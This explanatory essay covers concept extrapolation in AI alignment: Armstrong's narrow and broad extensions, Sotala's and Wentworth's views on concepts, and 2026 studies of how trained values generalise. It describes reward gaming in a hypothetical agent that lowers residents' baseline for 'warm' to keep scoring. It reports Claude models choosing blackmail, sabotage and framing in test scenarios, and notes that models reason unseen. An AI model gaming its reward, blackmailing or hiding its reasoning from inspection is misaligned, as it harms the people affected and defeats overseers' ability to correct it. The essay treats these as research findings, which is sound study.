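A user can teach a heating system what "warm" means in a bedroom without settling what it means in a swimming pool. More capable AI systems will encounter situations that nobody considered when teaching them a word. Stuart Armstrong has argued that a concept learned correctly from ordinary cases may have no settled meaning beyond them. If he is right, more ordinary examples will not help, because people have not yet decided what the word means in the new cases.

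### Chairs, cows and football on Mars

Most people have a rough definition of a chair, such as something people sit on, and remember many examples. Few have had to decide whether the edge of a table becomes a chair when someone sits on it. When Armstrong raises such cases, people usually add conditions to their definition or decide each case separately. They have a good deal of freedom in how they do this, so one person might call a mobile phone 5 percent a chair while somebody sits on it, and another might give a different figure. But Armstrong thinks a definition that makes the phone a full chair would be wrong, because it does not fit the examples people started with.

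A critic objected that a two-legged creature the size of a hamster might find a phone an excellent chair. Armstrong accepted that his test favours the human point of view, and thought it should, because he was trying to work out human values.

"Natural" is harder to apply. Everyone can pick out the natural things among an oak tree, some lice, an aircraft carrier and a window. But whether a cow is natural depends on how it was produced, even if every method produces exactly the same cow. It is not natural if genetic engineers made it, arguably natural if farmers bred it over centuries, and certainly natural if natural selection produced it. The answer is less clear if natural selection produced it because people had changed its surroundings, whether on purpose or without foreseeing the result.

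The cow is hard to classify because features that usually occur together, such as a natural process and a lack of human intention, do not occur together in this case. This differs from a borderline case of "hot", such as a mild day, which lies between clear cases on a single scale. Moving a threshold will not settle how to classify the cow, so someone has to decide which features matter. Armstrong suspects that something arguably natural can be found close to most artificial objects, so telling an AI to make only natural things might restrict it very little.

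Even exact rules depend on familiar conditions. Gravity on Mars is 38 percent as strong as on Earth, so a kick that carries a football 50 metres here would carry it at least 130 metres there, which is longer than any pitch. Organisers of a match on Mars would have to choose between keeping the size of the pitch and keeping the difficulty of scoring from one end to the other. The rules of football don't settle this choice, and they give even less guidance on Armstrong's example of players with jetpacks.

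Armstrong gives "respectful" as an example of a word people hope to teach an AI. People would label replies as respectful or disrespectful, with ordinary human exchanges in mind. Suppose an AI could predict what a person would decide before the person had thought about it. The labels would not show whether it was more respectful to mention the prediction or to keep quiet. Armstrong expects this kind of training to fail because he doubts that "respectful" has a meaningful definition across all situations, though he thinks a written definition would do worse.

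His doubt is an unproven judgment about the word. Some of the disagreement may also predate the new situation. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* warns that saying technology disrupts a concept can suggest that people agreed on it beforehand more than they did. For example, people already disagree about how polite an ordinary message is.

### Narrow and broad extensions

Armstrong uses the dispute over McCarthy's thermostat to explain the choice a designer faces. McCarthy was willing to say that the thermostat believed the room was too cold. Searle replied that any study of the mind has to distinguish people, who have beliefs, from thermostats, which do not. Human beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and nothing in a thermostat corresponds to these differences.

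McCarthy and Searle use "belief" in different senses, and Armstrong thinks the difference matters because people who hear that a machine has beliefs will expect other things of it, such as an ability to reason. McCarthy's sense is a narrow extension of the concept, which keeps only one property, an internal state that varies with the fact it is about. Searle's is a broad extension, which keeps the many properties that accompany belief in ordinary cases. Armstrong calls these properties the "web of connotations", and nobody has listed them all.

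A programmer can satisfy the narrow definition by connecting a thermometer to a variable named "belief about temperature", but this gives no reason to expect the program to reason about heat. Armstrong therefore sides with Searle, and sees the failure of early AI systems built from hand-written symbols as evidence for this view. That evidence is weak, since those systems also had little data and slow computers. Armstrong does not think an AI needs everything on Searle's list, since it could presumably do without superstition.

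"Good" can also be extended narrowly or broadly. A narrow extension applies one principle from ordinary morality everywhere, for example that a person's suffering matters equally however far away they are. The result is close to utilitarianism. A broad extension is an attempt to carry over all the qualities people expect of a good person, such as loyalty, kindness and honesty.

The broad and narrow senses of "good" lead to much the same behaviour in everyday life, because people built both from everyday cases. They would lead to different behaviour if someone left an elderly relative in the care of a powerful AI. An AI that was good in the broad sense would look after the relative, as a good person would, but one that was good in the narrow sense would do so only if this increased overall welfare. It might kill the relative if other people would benefit enough.

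The broad extension is more likely to preserve qualities that nobody thought to write down, but it is much harder to build. Loyalty and honesty conflict when a friend asks for a lie, so a designer has to weigh them against each other, as with the several scales that make up "healthy".

A broad extension can also preserve too much. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women went well. The men who wrote those words in 1776 did not mean to give women the vote. Keeping everything associated with the phrase at the time would have kept women excluded, and the reformers succeeded by applying the principle of equality more strictly than those men had.

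### Two successors to "hot"

Armstrong compares these choices with changes in scientific concepts. Some have one obvious successor. A car painted a new colour is still a car, and the energy of Newton's physics has a clear counterpart in relativity. But he says in the same interview that "it feels hot today" has at least two successors. One is how people feel. The other is the physicist's temperature, which is the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, a measure of disorder:

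T = dE / dS

On an ordinary day, the air's temperature and how hot it feels agree fairly well. Several hundred kilometres above the Earth, the air can exceed 1,000 °C, but it is so thin that it would transfer almost no heat to a person's skin. Whether that air is hot depends on whether the speaker means its temperature or how it feels.

Even "hotter" can be ambiguous, because having a higher temperature and giving off heat to the other object don't always go together. In some laboratory systems, adding energy reduces the entropy, which makes the temperature negative. Heat flows from such a system into anything with a positive temperature, so by the second test the system is hotter, even though its temperature is lower.

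An AI's reward can split in the same way. In one of Armstrong's examples, a system earns reward for pictures of smiling people, which all have the word "happy" written on them, while pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad". The reward fits two goals equally well, showing smiling people and showing the word "happy". The goals differ only once the system learns to change the writing and can produce an unsmiling face marked "happy".

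Armstrong proposes that the system detect when two features no longer occur together and generate several candidates for what its reward could mean. Unlabelled pictures can help. Suppose that every training picture shows either two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could also use the left-hand curve of either zero, or hundreds of other details. If it is then given many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can infer that the top and bottom digits are the features that vary separately, but not which of them the label was for.

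Someone could answer that question. If nobody is available, Armstrong suggests that the system act cautiously on all the candidates, for example by adding up the logarithms of their scores. Suppose that two candidates score each outcome from 0 to 1:

| Outcome | First candidate | Second candidate | Sum of scores | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.39 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −2.30 |

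Plain addition ranks B higher, though it is excellent on one reading and terrible on the other, while using logarithms ranks A higher because it is tolerable on both. Armstrong calls the logarithmic approach a placeholder, not a full method. It fails when the candidate readings directly oppose each other, since no option then does reasonably well on both.

### Lowering the standard for "warm"

Relative words allow another kind of failure. In a hypothetical example, an agent controls the temperature of a large indoor town and earns one point for every day that the residents call warm. They call a day warm if it is at least 2 °C above the average of the previous ten days. The town has been at 20 °C for a long time.

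The obvious method is to turn up the heating. A first day at 22 °C counts as warm, but it raises the average to 20.2 °C, so the second day has to reach 22.2 °C. To earn a point every day, the agent has to keep raising the temperature, which reaches 32 °C on the thirtieth day. If the equipment cannot go above 24 °C, the eighth day is the last warm one.

The agent can also change what the residents are used to. After ten days at 16 °C, a day at 18 °C counts as warm. The agent can then raise the temperature a little each day and earn points for eight days in a row without reaching the 20 °C the residents started with. It can repeat this indefinitely, but would earn nothing for keeping the town at a comfortable 20 °C.

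In symbols, the agent gets its point when

x > θ(b)

where x is today's temperature, b is what people are used to and θ is the threshold for "warm". An absolute goal such as "above 20 °C" leaves the agent only x to work on. With a relative goal it can also work on b. It could influence the threshold in other ways too, for instance by persuading residents to compare the day with the worst winter on record.

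Conitzer describes a similar failure in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a book chapter that imagines ants trying to make humans serve them. The humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. The reward is meant for removing a threat, but the humans farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies so that they have more to kill.

Several changes would stop the agent in the indoor town, each at a cost:

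- **Fix the standard in advance.** The designer scores each day by the threshold residents had before the agent started. A day at 18 °C then earns nothing. But the threshold stays the same even if the residents later change it for reasons of their own, such as new clothes or an ageing population.
- **Exclude the agent's influence.** The agent uses the threshold residents would have had if it had left the heating alone. This lets their standard change, but somebody has to estimate a town that never existed.
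- **Ask about the whole plan.** Residents who see all eighteen days in advance would probably refuse. They can only refuse plans they understand, though, and Conitzer points out that nobody could explain an anteater farm to an ant.
- **Reward more of what goes with warmth.** The agent also loses points when people shiver, wear coats indoors or complain. This is Armstrong's broad extension on a small scale, and it protects only the connotations that somebody thought to measure.

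Banning temperatures below 18 °C would reduce the problem but not remove the incentive, because the agent could still move the town's temperature up and down between 18 and 24 °C.

### Concepts as tools

When a concept can extend in several ways, which one people choose may depend on what the concept is for. Kaj Sotala explores this idea in *Concept Safety*, a series of essays that began in 2015, where he treats concepts as tools for achieving our values. Nicholas Shea gives a similar account in *Concept-metacognition*, where he calls concepts tools for thinking that can be better or worse for particular uses.

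Sotala borrows from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state's reward is what the agent gets there. Its value also includes the reward the agent can expect afterwards, so a state with no reward can have a value of 5 if the next step leads to a reward of 5. Sotala expects a creature to group situations that call for the same action or lead to the same rewards. He cites a 2015 program that learned to play the video game Space Invaders. The program's internal representations of two screens were often close together when the screens had similar values, even if the screens looked different.

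The ordinary thresholds for "hot" fit this account well. Someone who calls a cup hot often means it is uncomfortable to hold, while a cook who calls a pan hot means it is ready for the oil. Each threshold lies where the best action changes. A robot with metal hands would not have this reason to draw the line where people do.

Needs also explain how people adapted the concept of land ownership to air travel. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, at any height. After aircraft were invented, every flight might have needed permission from thousands of owners. Courts and legislators eventually limited ownership to a certain height. Sotala thinks they probably chose this because it took little from landowners and made flying possible.

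Sotala hopes an AI could extend its concepts in the same way. An AI might learn to stay inside a box, and then learn from quantum physics that location is less well defined than it had assumed. A human physicist who learns this still avoids stepping out of a sixth-floor window, because the fall would hurt. Sotala suggests that an AI should likewise judge a new definition by the rewards it would bring under the old picture of the world, though he says he has not worked out how to define this rigorously.

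The indoor town shows why the agent needs the right reward to begin with. If the agent chooses the meaning of "warm" that brings it the most reward, it will choose the one that makes the cold spells worthwhile. Landowners and pilots also wanted different things, and we could not tell from a single agent's reward whose needs should count.

Sotala himself proposed giving AI systems concepts like ours. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises his argument. Concepts such as well-being and rights have no explicit definition, but the brain seems to form its concepts with a fairly small set of mechanisms. An AI that used similar mechanisms might arrive at similar concepts.

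### Natural abstractions

Sotala also considered a more optimistic possibility, that the data themselves have one best organisation, which any good learner would find. He thought this assumed that the same organisation would suit both brains and computers, and that evolution had brought the brain close to it.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many human concepts are ones that any capable learner in our world would discover. Wentworth thinks a mind's values help determine which of these concepts it uses, but not which are available. For example, a visitor who cared about nothing on the Earth's surface would have no use for the concept "tree". If he is right, people could precisely specify a concept such as "tree" to an AI without first describing all their values.

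One test of a natural concept is that it summarises what different things have in common. Take two thermometers at opposite ends of a well-mixed room, each with an independent error. If the room's temperature varies over the year in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the correlation between the readings is

3² / (3² + 0.5²) = 0.97

If we know the room's true temperature, the remaining correlation between the thermometers' readings is zero because their errors are unrelated, so temperature passes the test. Knowing only that the room is hot, meaning above its yearly average, explains very little of the thermometers' agreement. Among hot days, their readings still have a correlation of 0.93.

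Wentworth also holds that natural concepts are separate from one another, so no different concept is extremely close to "tree". But two different thresholds, such as "above 25 °C" and "above 25.1 °C", can be as close together as anyone likes. When a critic argued that concepts should shift slightly with a learner's goals and training, Wentworth answered that different methods of sorting data into clusters disagree only slightly about where the clusters lie. This is a good answer for trees, but people who disagree about what counts as "hot" may differ only by a slight shift in the threshold.

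Clusters sometimes supply a threshold. People serve most drinks either well above or well below room temperature, so a learner that saw only the temperatures of drinks could discover the two groups and separate "hot drink" from "cold drink" with a cut-off anywhere in the gap. But the gap exists because people like their drinks that way. Air temperatures over a year usually have no such gap.

Wentworth said one of the most useful objections he received was a list of words that seem to presuppose a human being. "Behind" implies a viewer in a particular place, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences, and "too much" implies a norm. Wentworth replied that "behind" may need only vision, not a human brain. He conceded far more for words that carry human values, because an alien mind would have to model much of how people learn to use them. "Too hot" is one of these words, so even a perfect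 understanding of temperature would not be enough for a machine to understand McCarthy's "too cold".

Sotala offered a different kind of counterexample. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists thought this was a real island to shelter on in an emergency, and the navigators had great difficulty with Western maps, even though both groups sailed on the same ocean. They eventually understood each other, which Wentworth could count in his favour.

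Existing image models give him only partial support, since some represented lizards as similar to plants until researchers retrained them on human judgments.

### How trained values carried over in 2026

Armstrong's argument implies that the same examples can lead to different values in new situations. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, produced this effect deliberately. They first trained language models on documents about a written description of how the model should behave, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values, depending on which description their documents discussed.

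*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training Anthropic's model Claude. The tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, used such means after different kinds of training.

| Additional training | Tokens | Unethical actions |
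|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 percent |
| Similar situations, with the right action | 30 million | 15 percent |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning as well | about 30 million | about 3 percent |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million | about 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 percent |

In the last row, the training examples were conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. They worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a separate set of alignment tests, where training on situations like the original test had improved results only a little.

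The wording of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of unethical actions was 19 percent, so using a different kind of situation does not explain the whole benefit.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is long because it gives reasons for the values it describes. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. They tried this partly because training on a few traits might bring out the whole character if the model already knew how the traits fitted together. This is close to Armstrong's broad extension, with text supplying the connotations.

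These experiments show that training can carry a settled judgment into a new setting, which is encouraging but fairly modest. Blackmail, for example, is wrong both in a chat and when an agent is using software tools, and people who read the test cases readily say so. The experiments do not test cases such as the engineered cow, where people have no settled judgment.

Even settled judgments often fail to carry over to new situations. Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. If a model has extended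 "honest" in an unexpected way, its written reasoning may not show it, which is one reason his team is developing ways to inspect a model's internal activity.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues picked the methods that worked best and tested them on older models. They had also seen narrow learning when Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the fictional situations if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

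OpenAI is nevertheless relying more on its models' judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, now has five central values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has removed much of the detailed guidance on style. A new part of the Model Spec explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what a person wants. This should help with missing comparison classes, but less so when the person has never considered the question.

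A model then has to learn a lot from the examples in such a document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several reasons support at once, so a model does not learn from them what to do in difficult cases. If the honest reply is also the kind one in every example, a model cannot learn from the examples whether to put honesty or kindness first when they conflict. The networks that learned "big" only from circles and rectangles had the same problem.

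### Limiting what the system may do

Designers could instead try to keep an AI in situations where their words still work. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, by Joe Carlsmith, discusses the fear that an AI's values will differ from ours in ways that become disastrous when it pursues them with great power. Carlsmith agrees that this would be a problem for an AI that pursued long-term goals as hard as possible, but argues that people do not need to build one. A slightly wrong idea of "good" might do little harm in a system with more limited aims.

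Conitzer shows how limits on action could cause harm. In one of his stories, the humans are allowed to act only in ways the ants can recognise. When a fungus infects the ants, the humans can lead sick ants away from the colony, but they cannot use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. In another story, the humans are allowed to do more, and a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand spaceships. Conitzer doubts that this question has an answer.

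People may be in a better position than the comparison with ants suggests. Ants could never have debated who owns airspace, but people settled the question within a few decades of the first flights. If an AI had to wait for permission, it could describe the drug, and people could ask about the drug's effects before deciding whether to allow it.
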